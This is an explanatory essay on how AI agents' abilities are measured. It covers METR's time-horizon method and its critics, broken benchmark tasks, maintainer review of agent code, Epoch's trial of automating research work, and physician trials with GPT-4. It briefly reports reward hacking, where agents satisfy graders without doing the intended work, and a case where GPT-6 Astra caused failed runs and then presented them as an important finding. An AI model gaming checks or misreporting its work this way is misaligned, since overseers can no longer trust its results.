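METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In one of the easier groups, the agent looks up simple facts on Wikipedia to answer questions. A task of several hours might involve debugging a complicated system in which each fix reveals a new problem. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which sets out the procedure, explains that each task must be self-contained, with a clear success criterion that a program can check.

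A language model can't run programs or edit files by itself, so METR connects it to a scaffold, software that carries out the model's commands and returns the results. The scaffold may be a simple research tool or a commercial product such as Claude Code. Staff first try the agent on a small development set of tasks to choose the scaffold and fix faults unrelated to the model's ability. They then run it on a separate, larger set to avoid tuning the scaffold to the tasks that count toward the score.

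The agent attempts each task six times, with no memory of its other attempts. It works until it submits a result or reaches a limit on time or tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes). An automated grader then marks the result. If the agent succeeds in four of the six attempts, its pass rate on that task is 67%.

The score isn't final until METR has checked for reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the grader without doing the intended work. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and several people review them. Staff also check whether the agent had enough tokens. The roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

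Repeating each task shows whether an agent is unreliable or can't do some of the work. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks near that length, which took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would have helped with only some of its failures.

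### From pass rates to a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), an earlier version of their paper on long software tasks. They measured a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person because agents seemed to have more trouble linking many steps together than carrying out any one of them. For example, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time but can't recover from a mistake has an 80% chance of completing 22 steps and only a 50% chance of completing 69.

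METR measures how long a task takes by paying skilled professionals, who average about five years' experience, to do it as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to unusually slow attempts than an ordinary average. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. When it has no reliable human times, METR uses estimates.

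It then fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success, p, to the human time for a task, t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k)

H is the 50% time horizon, because p is one half when t equals H. The other number, k, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. You can rewrite the formula as

log(p / (1 − p)) = k × (log H − log t)

so this is a logistic curve in the logarithm of human time. The quantity p / (1 − p) is the odds of success, such as 4 to 1 for a probability of 80%. Fitting the curve means choosing the H and k that best match the agent's successes and failures.

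Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks of each of four lengths, with six runs per task:

| Human time | Successful runs | Pass rate | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 53 of 60 | 88% | 89% |
| 1 hour | 40 of 60 | 67% | 67% |
| 4 hours | 20 of 60 | 33% | 33% |
| 16 hours | 7 of 60 | 12% | 11% |

The best fit has H = 2 hours and k = 1, so the 50% horizon is two hours even though no task had that length. With k = 1, the odds of success are H/t. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so t must be a quarter of H, which makes the 80% horizon 30 minutes.

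One curve has to fit both the easy and the hard tasks. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) warns that if an agent gets better at very long tasks, the curve may flatten and the agent's 80% horizon may fall, even though it has not got worse at any task.

A tenfold increase in the horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take people 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

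### Why an eight-hour horizon doesn't replace a working day

An agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours fails half the time on tasks of that length. If k = 1, as in the example, its 80% horizon is two hours. METR notes that some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, because failures are costly or hard to spot. This agent's 98% horizon, calculated with the same formula, is about ten minutes.

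That last figure is an extrapolation. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks of each length, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them. If mistakes in the test made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would come out as zero.

Most working days consist of several smaller jobs. The same agent has an 89% chance of completing a one-hour task. If the outcomes are independent, its chance of completing eight in a row is 39%, and somebody has to find out which ones failed. For the same reason, METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a 1,000-hour task.

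The eight hours are also how long the work would take a person new to it, and a maintainer could do it much faster. The figure applies only to the kinds of work in the test. When METR used the same method on tasks where an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. In its January note, METR estimated Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

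The horizon measures the length of the tasks an agent can complete by how long they take a person. People often misread it as the time an agent can keep working without help. An agent usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person, so a task that takes a person two hours may take the agent much less. Two agents that complete the same tasks have the same horizon, even if one is slower.

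### What the tests leave out

Kwa and colleagues acknowledged that their tasks were tidier than most paid work. Tests of this kind usually remove several common sources of difficulty:

- The goal is clear, because a program has to be able to mark the result. An employee whose manager asks for "a better report" must first find out what would make it better.
- Nobody else is involved. The agent doesn't have to persuade a colleague, negotiate with a supplier or ask a customer what they meant.
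- The instructions contain the necessary background. In an office, some of it may exist only in old conversations.
- Mistakes are cheap. An agent can usually correct a bad command, but it can't take back an email it has sent to 5,000 customers.
- Resources are seldom scarce, and the surroundings don't change while the agent works.

The researchers scored their longer tasks on 16 features that make work messy, and agents did worse on the messier ones. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that no model had a success rate above 30% on the messier half. He argues that this should have been the headline result, because those tasks were closest to real software engineering.

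The 30% figure is out of date as a measure of what agents can do, since it comes from models released by early 2025. Kwa and colleagues also found fairly similar rates of improvement on messier and tidier tasks, which supports using the trend for both. But their tasks averaged only 3.2 out of 16 for messiness and none scored above 8, whereas they thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Their finding is therefore weak evidence about progress on work that messy.

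Witkin's other main objection is that the human times are too long, which inflates the horizons. METR had only about three successful human attempts per task, mostly by people it found through its staff's contacts. It paid them $50 to $100 an hour, with bonuses for success and for the fastest time. Anyone who didn't expect to be the fastest could earn more by working slowly. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

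METR usually replies that such errors matter little for the trend. If every human time is three times too long, every horizon is too, and the time horizons take to double stays the same. Witkin answers that the errors may differ between short and long tasks. Suppose the best models improve from a horizon of 15 minutes to one of 4 hours in 28 months. That is a 16-fold increase, or one doubling every seven months. If a specialist would need only 10 minutes for the shorter tasks and an hour for the longer ones, the increase is sixfold, and the doubling time is about 11 months.

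*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a later reanalysis, gives METR's reply some support. It allowed for uncertainty in the human times and for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves were less stable. Counting the failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, because tasks that people tried and failed to finish must have been harder than the successful times suggested. An error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

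The reanalysis could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could change the doubling time. Witkin's objection therefore weakens claims such as "this agent can do five hours of human work" more than it weakens the finding that models are quickly becoming able to complete longer tasks of the same tidy kind.

### Why a score can be too low

Tidy tasks make agents look more useful than they are, but other features of a test, such as a faulty grader, can hide what an agent can do. After OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The leading models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then examined the benchmark's 731 public tasks and withdrew its recommendation.

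In the review described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. Agents investigated each one by running its tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision on whether it was broken. Separately, five experienced engineers examined each flagged task. The researcher found 200 broken tasks and the engineers found 249, so OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

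Many of the faults make correct work fail. Some tests require details that the instructions never mentioned. For example, the instructions might ask for a program that rejects invalid dates, while a hidden test requires the exact message "Date not recognised". An agent that rejects the date with the words "Invalid date" has done the job but fails. Other tests check for whole features that the agent could not reasonably have known about. Both kinds of test were often reasonable in their original setting, where a programmer wrote them to check one particular change after a long discussion with colleagues. Some instructions also mislead the agent about what the program should do.

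The engineers also judged that the main problem with 9.4% of the tasks was that the tests checked too little, so incomplete work could pass.

These faults make the 80.3% hard to interpret. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the agent's pass rate on the sound ones could be anywhere from about 72%, if it passed every broken task, to 100%, if it failed only broken ones. In either case it must have passed some broken tasks, so a broken task isn't necessarily impossible to pass.

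A small budget can also lower a score. The Decoder reports that coding benchmarks often limit an agent to between $1 and $10 of computing per task, even when a person would need weeks. Doubling the budget doesn't always help, but a test that stops an agent early can't show whether it would have succeeded with a larger budget.

Elicitation has a similar effect, since a poor scaffold can make a good model perform below its ability. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critical post from April 2026, argued that METR should test models with the commercial tools that programmers use. The post acknowledges in a correction that METR had already tried Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Code and found no significant difference. That is reassuring for one model and one tool, but some scaffolds have made a large difference to other models.

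When an agent is tested alone, nobody corrects its small errors. Suppose an agent passes 60% of its tasks and fails another 20% because of a single mistake that a person could fix in five minutes. It would score 60% when tested alone. Someone working with the agent would get acceptable results on 80% of the tasks, but would have to check all of its work and spend five minutes on each task that needed fixing.

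### When agents outgrow the tasks

To estimate a 50% horizon well, METR needs tasks that the agent often fails. Otherwise it has to extrapolate the curve beyond its data. Suppose the longest tasks in a test take people 16 hours, and an agent succeeds on 90% of them. With k = 1, its odds of success are 9 to 1, so its horizon is 9 × 16 = 144 hours. If it succeeds on 95%, the odds are 19 to 1 and the horizon is 304 hours. A difference of five percentage points, which a few broken tasks could easily cause, more than doubles the estimate.

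This happened to METR during 2026. In January it enlarged its test from 170 tasks to 228, adding more long ones, and METR (2026) reported that the new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals. But the best models were already close to the limit of what the test could measure. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The January note could not establish whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

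Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR put its horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the test had only 19 software tasks of more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once. The human times for many of the long tasks were also estimated rather than measured. A METR employee, replying to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, agreed that the model's horizon was too long for the test to measure accurately. Since May, METR has warned that any figure above 16 hours is unreliable.

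Progress can be clear even when the intervals are this wide. In January, Cotra predicted that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this was much too low, partly because agents had done some very well-specified jobs, such as writing a C compiler, that would take a person weeks or months.

Adding longer tasks is the obvious remedy, but they are hard to make, even with plenty of money. Timing people is a particular obstacle because three attempts at a month-long task take three months of skilled work, and some of them may fail.

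### Programs that take people weeks to write

Epoch AI and METR addressed the shortage with MirrorCode, a benchmark in which an agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The 25 programs include a file compression tool, interpreters for programming languages and software for biologists. The new version must produce exactly the same output as the original, including on tests the agent never sees. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the hardest programs would take an engineer without AI weeks or months.

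Epoch AI bases its published ranking on the 15 medium and large programs. The agent rebuilds each program in two programming languages, generally Go and Ada, and attempts each of the resulting 30 tasks three times. Requiring a less common language such as Ada makes it harder for the agent to copy the original from memory.

One of the programs is gotree, a toolkit for biologists with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. With a $10 limit, the agent would have had to stop after spending 4% of the $251, and would presumably have failed. One attempt at another of the largest tasks ran for 19 days and cost $2,600.

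In mid-2026, Opus 4.7 had the highest score, at 56%, and every model failed the most complex programs. That score is impressive for tasks this large, but the models had probably seen the original code in training, because it is public. Epoch AI tested whether the models had memorised the programs. Agents rebuilt several that they showed no sign of having memorised and failed to rebuild some that they did seem to have memorised, so memorisation can't fully explain the scores.

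The weeks in MirrorCode are also not equivalent to the hours in METR's earlier test. By April, Opus 4.6, whose horizon on that test was about 12 hours, had rebuilt a 16,000-line program. If a person would need at least two 40-hour weeks for such a program, a 12-hour horizon with k = 1 implies at most a 13% chance of success. The agent may have been lucky, but exact copying probably suits agents better than most work of the same length. The original program determines everything the new one should do, so the agent never has to decide what would be useful. METR's staff consider the MirrorCode tasks less representative than their earlier ones, and models had partly mastered them before the benchmark was finished.

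### Work without a checkable answer

In November 2026 METR published a new version of its test, with much longer tasks and some that require judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. In January, METR reported a long-run trend of one doubling every six or seven months.

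Most human times in the new test are estimates, so the horizon of one working week is rough. If the estimates were off by a factor of 2.3, the figure from ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, a 40-hour horizon could really be 17 hours or 92 hours.

The results on judgement were weaker. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, which its researchers then scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

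People have to score such designs by hand, and METR has few tasks of this kind, so it can't yet say how fast models are improving at them. That is partly why Kinniment and colleagues say the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure. A test with thousands of checkable answers can detect a small improvement, but a few experts rating a few proposals may disagree with one another by more than the models differ.

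Records of ordinary use suggest a much larger gap. OpenAI and Google have published data on how often their agents succeed at tasks that employees give them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the 80% horizons from these data with figures extrapolated from METR's chart. The horizons from use are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while the extrapolated ones are roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times longer. Naam concludes that tests with checkable answers favour clear-cut tasks over messy real work, and that forecasts based on them are badly wrong.

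The direction of this difference is believable, and OpenAI reports that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones. The size is less certain, partly because Naam estimated these models' horizons from an index of other benchmarks rather than using horizons measured by METR. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of employees' requests are impossible, because a file is missing or the idea can't work, an agent must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With k = 1, that alone would cut its 80% horizon to about a quarter, which would explain part of a 33-fold difference but far from all of it.

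## Would people accept the work that agents complete alone?

An automated grader marks a code change by running tests, but the people who maintain a project also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves everything else working. In a study published in March 2026 to measure how much difference this makes, METR asked maintainers whether they would merge (accept into the project) changes that agents had written for issues in SWE-bench Verified.

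### Four maintainers and 296 changes

METR recruited two maintainers of scikit-learn, one of Sphinx (which builds documentation) and one of pytest (which runs tests). They reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 issues. The oldest model was the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5 from late 2025.

The maintainers worked on GitHub, as usual, and METR did not tell them who had written each change. They either accepted the change or asked for revisions, gave their main reason if they did not accept it, and rated how close it was to being ready to merge. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if other reviewers judged their reviews good, so they did not earn more by approving changes quickly.

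Of the 296 changes, 265 had passed the automated grader and 31 had failed. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed, and used those 31 to check this assumption. The 31 changes covered 27 issues, and the grader had rejected a valid fix for only one of those issues.

The reviews differed from normal ones in two ways. Maintainers couldn't run the project's automatic checks, so METR told them the changes had passed tests. Nobody had told the agents to write proper tests, so METR also asked maintainers to overlook missing ones, which favoured the agents.

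### Allowing for strict reviewers

Reviewers disagree, and a strict one may reject code that a colleague would accept. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 human fixes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them, although on average they rated them 90% of the way to being mergeable.

METR therefore divides each agent's acceptance rate by 68%:

adjusted rate = acceptance rate ÷ 0.68

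Maintainers accepted 68% of the human fixes, so if they accept 34% of an agent's attempts, its adjusted rate is 0.34 ÷ 0.68 = 50%. An adjusted rate of 100% would mean they accepted the agent's work as often as the human fixes.

On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the automated pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. These two gaps imply that about 58% of attempts passed the tests and maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. Maintainers would therefore reject about 60% of the changes that passed, or a little over 40% after the adjustment. METR summarizes this by saying that roughly half would not be merged.

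The adjustment is imprecise because it depends on only 47 fixes. By a rough calculation, the 68% figure has a 95% interval from about 55% to 81%. METR's published intervals don't include this uncertainty. But even if the true figure were 55%, the average adjusted rate would be 41%, still well below 58%.

The comparison with people is also somewhat unfair to the agents, because the human fixes had already gone through review and revision before the projects merged them, and a maintainer might recognise one. If METR had used people's first drafts, maintainers would probably have accepted fewer than 68%, and the agents' adjusted rates would have been higher.

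### Reasons for refusing a change that passed

METR sorted the maintainers' reasons by how serious the problem was. The mildest was poor code quality, such as code that was long-winded or ignored the project's standards. Some changes solved the issue but broke something else. Others passed the tests without properly solving the issue, which can happen because tests cover only the cases their writer thought of.

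The reasons for rejection show progress that the acceptance rate does not. Claude 4 Opus had barely more changes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its unsuccessful attempts passed the tests and fell short only on code quality. Someone working with the agent would notice this improvement, since tidying working code usually takes less time than debugging broken code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models.

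Maintainers' objections to small details can't explain most of the gap between how often the agents' work passed automated tests and how often maintainers would accept it. METR also tried an easier standard, counting a change as successful if it passed the tests and a maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human fixes met this standard. After a similar adjustment, the agents' scores were still only about half their automated pass rates.

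### Whether acceptance is improving more slowly

Across five models, automated pass rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than adjusted acceptance rates, with a standard error of 5.5 points. If this continued, benchmark scores would exaggerate agents' usefulness more each year. But the difference isn't significant at the usual 5% level, and five models is a small sample.

The result also depends on which data METR includes. When it counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On the scikit-learn issues, acceptance rose faster than the pass rate.

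A widening gap in percentage points wouldn't necessarily mean that quality was falling behind. Suppose the adjusted acceptance rate is always 60% of the pass rate, so a change that passes the tests is always equally likely to be acceptable. If the pass rate rises from 40% to 70%, the acceptance rate rises from 24% to 42%, and the gap grows from 16 points to 28.

### One attempt and no feedback

The agents in METR's study had one attempt and never saw the maintainers' comments, whereas a human contributor whose change isn't good enough usually gets comments and tries again. METR therefore does not claim that the agents were incapable of acceptable work, and thinks better prompting could solve many of the remaining problems with quality and project standards. A fairer comparison would give people and agents the same feedback and measure how long each took to finish.

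The study also used a single benchmark and one set of software for running the models, and its newest model is now more than a year old. Its results are good evidence that test pass rates overstated how much of these agents' work people would accept at the first attempt, but they provide little evidence of how large the difference would be for the agents of late 2026.

### The smaller study from 2025

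Agents did worse on harder work in METR's August 2025 study, where none of 15 submissions was ready to merge. Fifteen of the study's 18 issues came from stdlib, a JavaScript library with 8 million lines of code, and three came from Hypothesis, a tool for testing Python programs. The issues had taken maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The original fixes changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the sample from SWE-bench Verified.

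The reviewers in 2025 were METR staff, who counted missing tests and documentation as faults. Only four of the 15 submissions passed the human developers' tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three lacked adequate documentation and three had problems such as incorrect formatting. One had a fault in its main function that the developers' tests did not detect. Most of these faults were nearly as common in the four submissions that passed as in the 11 that failed, so the reviewers could infer little about the rest of the work from a pass.

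The agent's work could still save a person time. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a submission mergeable, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. The original fixes took about 78 minutes, so starting from the agent's version would save about 36 minutes. In the model from earlier, p is zero but q, the fraction of the by-hand time that the agent's output saves, is about 0.46. The agent would save time overall if prompting and review took less than 36 minutes. METR calls its repair times very rough, and the people who estimated them had not written the original fixes.

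A commenter on *METR research update*, a LessWrong post about the study, wanted it repeated with a newer model because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was notorious for ignoring what users wanted. The March study partly did this, and the gap between passing and acceptance remained with all five models. But the March study left out the requirement to write tests, which no submission that passed in 2025 had met. If maintainers had enforced that requirement in March, they would probably have accepted fewer of the agents' changes.

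### Trying to automate a research group

Most office work can't be checked by running tests, so someone has to decide whether it is good enough. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes how Anson Ho, a researcher there, gave agents some of his regular tasks in February 2026. The agents failed every task, but Ho predicted that this would change by the end of the decade.

Epoch AI then tried a larger version with 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools and planning experiments. Epoch reports that each of six models got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get, and had one attempt at each task with no human help.

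*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports how the models did against the checklists that Epoch would use for a human employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. If an employee had submitted any of this work, Epoch would have rejected it or required revisions.

An agent can score 65% and still finish almost no tasks, so the score isn't the share of work that is automated. Suppose a task has ten requirements, and an agent has a 65% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. It would meet all ten only about 1% of the time. To meet all ten half the time, it would need about a 93% chance of meeting each one. Real requirements aren't independent, so these figures are only illustrative.

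Some requirements were also harder to meet than others. The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into useful experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of the tested models' output that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the tested models' abilities. A reader who trusted the report would have learned something false, which is much worse than finding an unfinished paragraph. On another task, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite seeing many examples of Epoch's graphics, while an Epoch designer made a clean one.

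The results exclude a basic charting task, which Hong and colleagues dropped because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates this step. Removing tasks that agents have mastered keeps a test challenging, but it also makes agents more likely to fail everything that remains. The score therefore doesn't show what share of all Epoch's work agents can do.

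Hong again found that no model met the employee standard in the November round, which included the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. An agent's work can improve a lot and still fall short of that standard. The result is useful to an employer deciding whether to stop checking an agent's work, but is little help in estimating how much time that work would save.

Some employees' first drafts might also score below 100%. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human fixes, which shows how much a score can depend on how strict the reviewer is.

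### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate

Udinmwen (2026), writing for the technology site TechRadar, reports that, according to figures OpenAI published, its agents finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This is a considerable achievement for agents working without help, but they failed more than half the time.

The success rate varied greatly with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, which involve watching a model's training for signs of trouble, but at only 25% of complex coding tasks related to inference, which means running a trained model. A change in the mix of tasks can therefore change the average even if the agents stay the same. The average for these two kinds of work would be about 66% if researchers delegated three checks for every coding task, and about 39% if the ratio were reversed.

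Researchers also decide which tasks to delegate. If they keep the hardest ones for themselves, the success rate will be higher than it would be on all their work. But delegating takes little effort, so they may also give agents tasks with little chance of success, which lowers the rate. As agents improve, people will probably give them harder work, so the rate could stay at 46% even as agents become much more useful.

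The completion rate also depends on who judges the work. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success in its earlier figures on delegated work. If it did the same for the 46%, some of the tasks counted as complete might not satisfy a colleague who had to rely on the result. The 46% is therefore hard to compare with the judgments of METR's maintainers or Epoch's staff, and the higher figure doesn't show that OpenAI's agents did better work.

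### Why projects merge most submitted agent code

Open-source projects accept far more agent code than these results might suggest. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 567 pull requests that developers created with Claude Code for 157 projects between February and April 2025. The projects merged 83.8% of them, compared with 91.0% of pull requests that the same developers wrote for the same projects without the agent.

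The 83.8% merge rate and the 2025 slowdown can both be true, though Agarwal and colleagues describe them as inconsistent. A merge rate doesn't measure time. If a developer spends two hours repairing an agent's code that would have taken one hour to write by hand, the change still counts as merged.

The rate is also higher than the agent's own success rate because developers choose what to submit. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, and its work is acceptable as it stands on 40 of them, repairable on 30 and useless on 30. The developer repairs most of the repairable work, throws away most of the useless work and submits the rest:

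| Agent's first result | Tasks | Submitted | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable as it stands | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Repairable | 30 | 30, of which the developer has repaired 25 | 25 |
| Useless | 30 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 75 | 65 |

The project merges 65 of the 75 submissions, or 87%, although only 40% of the agent's work was acceptable without human help. The merge rate depends partly on the developer's habits. With the same agent, a developer who submitted everything without repairing it would have a merge rate of 40%.

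Watanabe and colleagues could not count the work that developers discarded or repaired before submitting it, because pull requests do not record it. After submission, projects merged 475 of the 567 pull requests, 261 of them without further changes. That is 54.9% of the merged pull requests and 46% of all those submitted.

Nearly half of the revised pull requests needed bug fixes. Others had problems with documentation, code structure or style, much like those METR's reviewers found. But pull requests that developers wrote without the agent often needed revision too. Of those that were merged, 58.5% needed no changes, which is not significantly different from the agent's 54.9%. Claude also helped revise 41% of the agent pull requests that needed changes, which supports METR's view that agents could fix some of their failures if they got feedback.

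Some features of the sample probably raised the rate further. Watanabe and colleagues left out 176 agent pull requests because they couldn't find enough human ones by the same developers for comparison. The sample therefore favours developers who already contributed to the project and knew what its maintainers would accept. Half of the merged agent pull requests were accepted within about 75 minutes, which suggests that many were small or uncontroversial, or that some developers could approve their own work.

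Other factors lowered the acceptance rate. Developers had created five of the 92 unmerged pull requests only to trigger automatic checks. In 11 more cases, the team had chosen another solution. Watanabe and colleagues conclude that most rejections had more to do with the project's circumstances than with flaws in the AI's code. This is doubtful, because 59 of the 92 were closed without explanation.

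Merge rates for the same agent also differ widely between samples. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) used data from 50 repositories and estimated that projects merge 84.3% of Claude's pull requests. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) sampled 33,596 agent pull requests and found a merge rate of 59% for Claude Code. The samples contain different projects, developers and kinds of task, so neither percentage is a fixed property of the agent. Unmerged changes in the second sample tended to be bigger, so a developer could probably raise the merge rate just by giving the agent smaller jobs.

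*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents, which found that a merge is weak evidence of the code's quality afterwards. Agarwal and colleagues found that after projects adopted agents, software that scans code for likely faults gave about 18% more warnings. Reviewers may have missed these problems, or thought them too minor to hold up a useful change.

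## What happens when people, AI, and people with AI do the same task?

Productivity trials and autonomous tests usually involve different tasks and standards, so it is hard to tell from them how much of an AI's ability carries over into the work of people who use it. Researchers can find out by giving the same tasks to three groups, or arms: people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. Graders then mark all the work by the same rules, ideally without knowing who produced it.

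### What each comparison shows

Let H, A and C be the average scores of people alone, AI alone and the combined arm. Then

C − H = (A − H) + (C − A)

The left side is uplift. On the right, A − H is the AI's lead over people, and C − A is what people add to the AI's work or take away from it.

Suppose people alone score 60, AI alone scores 80 and people with AI score 70. A trial without the AI-alone arm would measure an uplift of 10 points, and readers might conclude that the AI was mediocre. If they saw only the AI's score of 80 from an autonomous test, they might expect people to gain 20 points from using it. A trial with all three arms would show that the AI scored 20 points higher than people alone, but that people gained only 10 points from using it.

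When people with AI score lower than the AI alone, that suggests a problem in how they work with it. The people in this example could have scored 80 by handing in the AI's answers unchanged, so the AI's ability didn't limit them to 70. Either they didn't get its best answers, or they got them and then changed or ignored them.

This reasoning works only if the AI gets the same information, tools and time in both arms. If researchers spend a week perfecting the prompt for the AI-alone arm, while people in the combined arm write their own in a minute, part of the difference in results comes from how well the AI was prompted.

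Even when the combined arm does better than AI alone, people may not be using the AI as well as they could. Suppose a person would get 60 of 100 cases right and an AI would get 80 right. Both are right on 50 cases, only the AI on 30, only the person on 10, and neither on the last 10. The person sees both answers and chooses one. Their score is then

C = 80 + r − w

where r is the number of wrong AI answers that they replace with their own right ones, and w is the number of right AI answers that they replace with wrong ones. Always trusting the AI gives 80, and perfect choices give 90. Tossing a coin whenever they disagree gives 70, which is better than working alone but worse than leaving the job to the AI. To beat the AI, r must be larger than w, which is hard when the AI is right in three quarters of the disagreements that matter.

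In principle, people with AI should do at least as well as the better of the two alone. The Decoder describes a hypothetical curve that METR drew to illustrate this in a 2026 study of agents working alone. If people decide wisely when and how to use AI, the curve for the combination lies above the curves for people and AI alone. Results from experiments in medicine have been much less encouraging.

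### Physicians with and without GPT-4

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues compared physicians without GPT-4, physicians with it, and GPT-4 alone (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). They randomly assigned 50 American physicians to work with or without the model, and both groups could use their normal reference sources. Each physician had an hour to complete up to six written cases adapted from real patients. The cases had never been public, so GPT-4 should not have seen them in training.

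For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders scored every part without knowing which group the answer came from.

The physicians' median score was 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −4 to +8. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, and it scored an estimated 16 points higher than the physicians without AI, with an interval from 2 to 30.

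In the formula's terms, A − H is about 16 and C − H is about 2, so C − A is about −14. Physicians using the AI gained only about an eighth of its lead over physicians without it. That fraction is a rough estimate, because the intervals are wide and the AI-alone arm consisted of just three runs through the cases. But a trial that compared only physicians with and without AI would have found almost no benefit, and would not have shown how well the model scored alone.

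All 22 physicians whose transcripts survived had used GPT-4, so the physicians did not simply ignore it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, lists several explanations that Goh and colleagues proposed. The physicians may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. The review notes that the trial tested none of these explanations.

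Poor prompting is a plausible explanation, because the researchers refined the prompt for the AI-alone arm over several rounds, while 16 of the 25 physicians with access to GPT-4 had never used such a model or used one less than once a month. The scoring may also have favoured the model. Blank answers earned no points, so a system that quickly fills in every box can score well without being much better at finding the disease. Part of the 14-point loss could therefore come from physicians writing shorter answers rather than rejecting good advice.

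Researchers can test whether interaction is the problem by keeping the model the same and changing how people work with it. *From Tool to Teammate*, a later randomized trial prompted by this result, did this with a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate on diagnoses. If physicians do better with such a version than with an ordinary chatbot using the same model on the same cases, the earlier loss cannot have been due to the model lacking medical knowledge.

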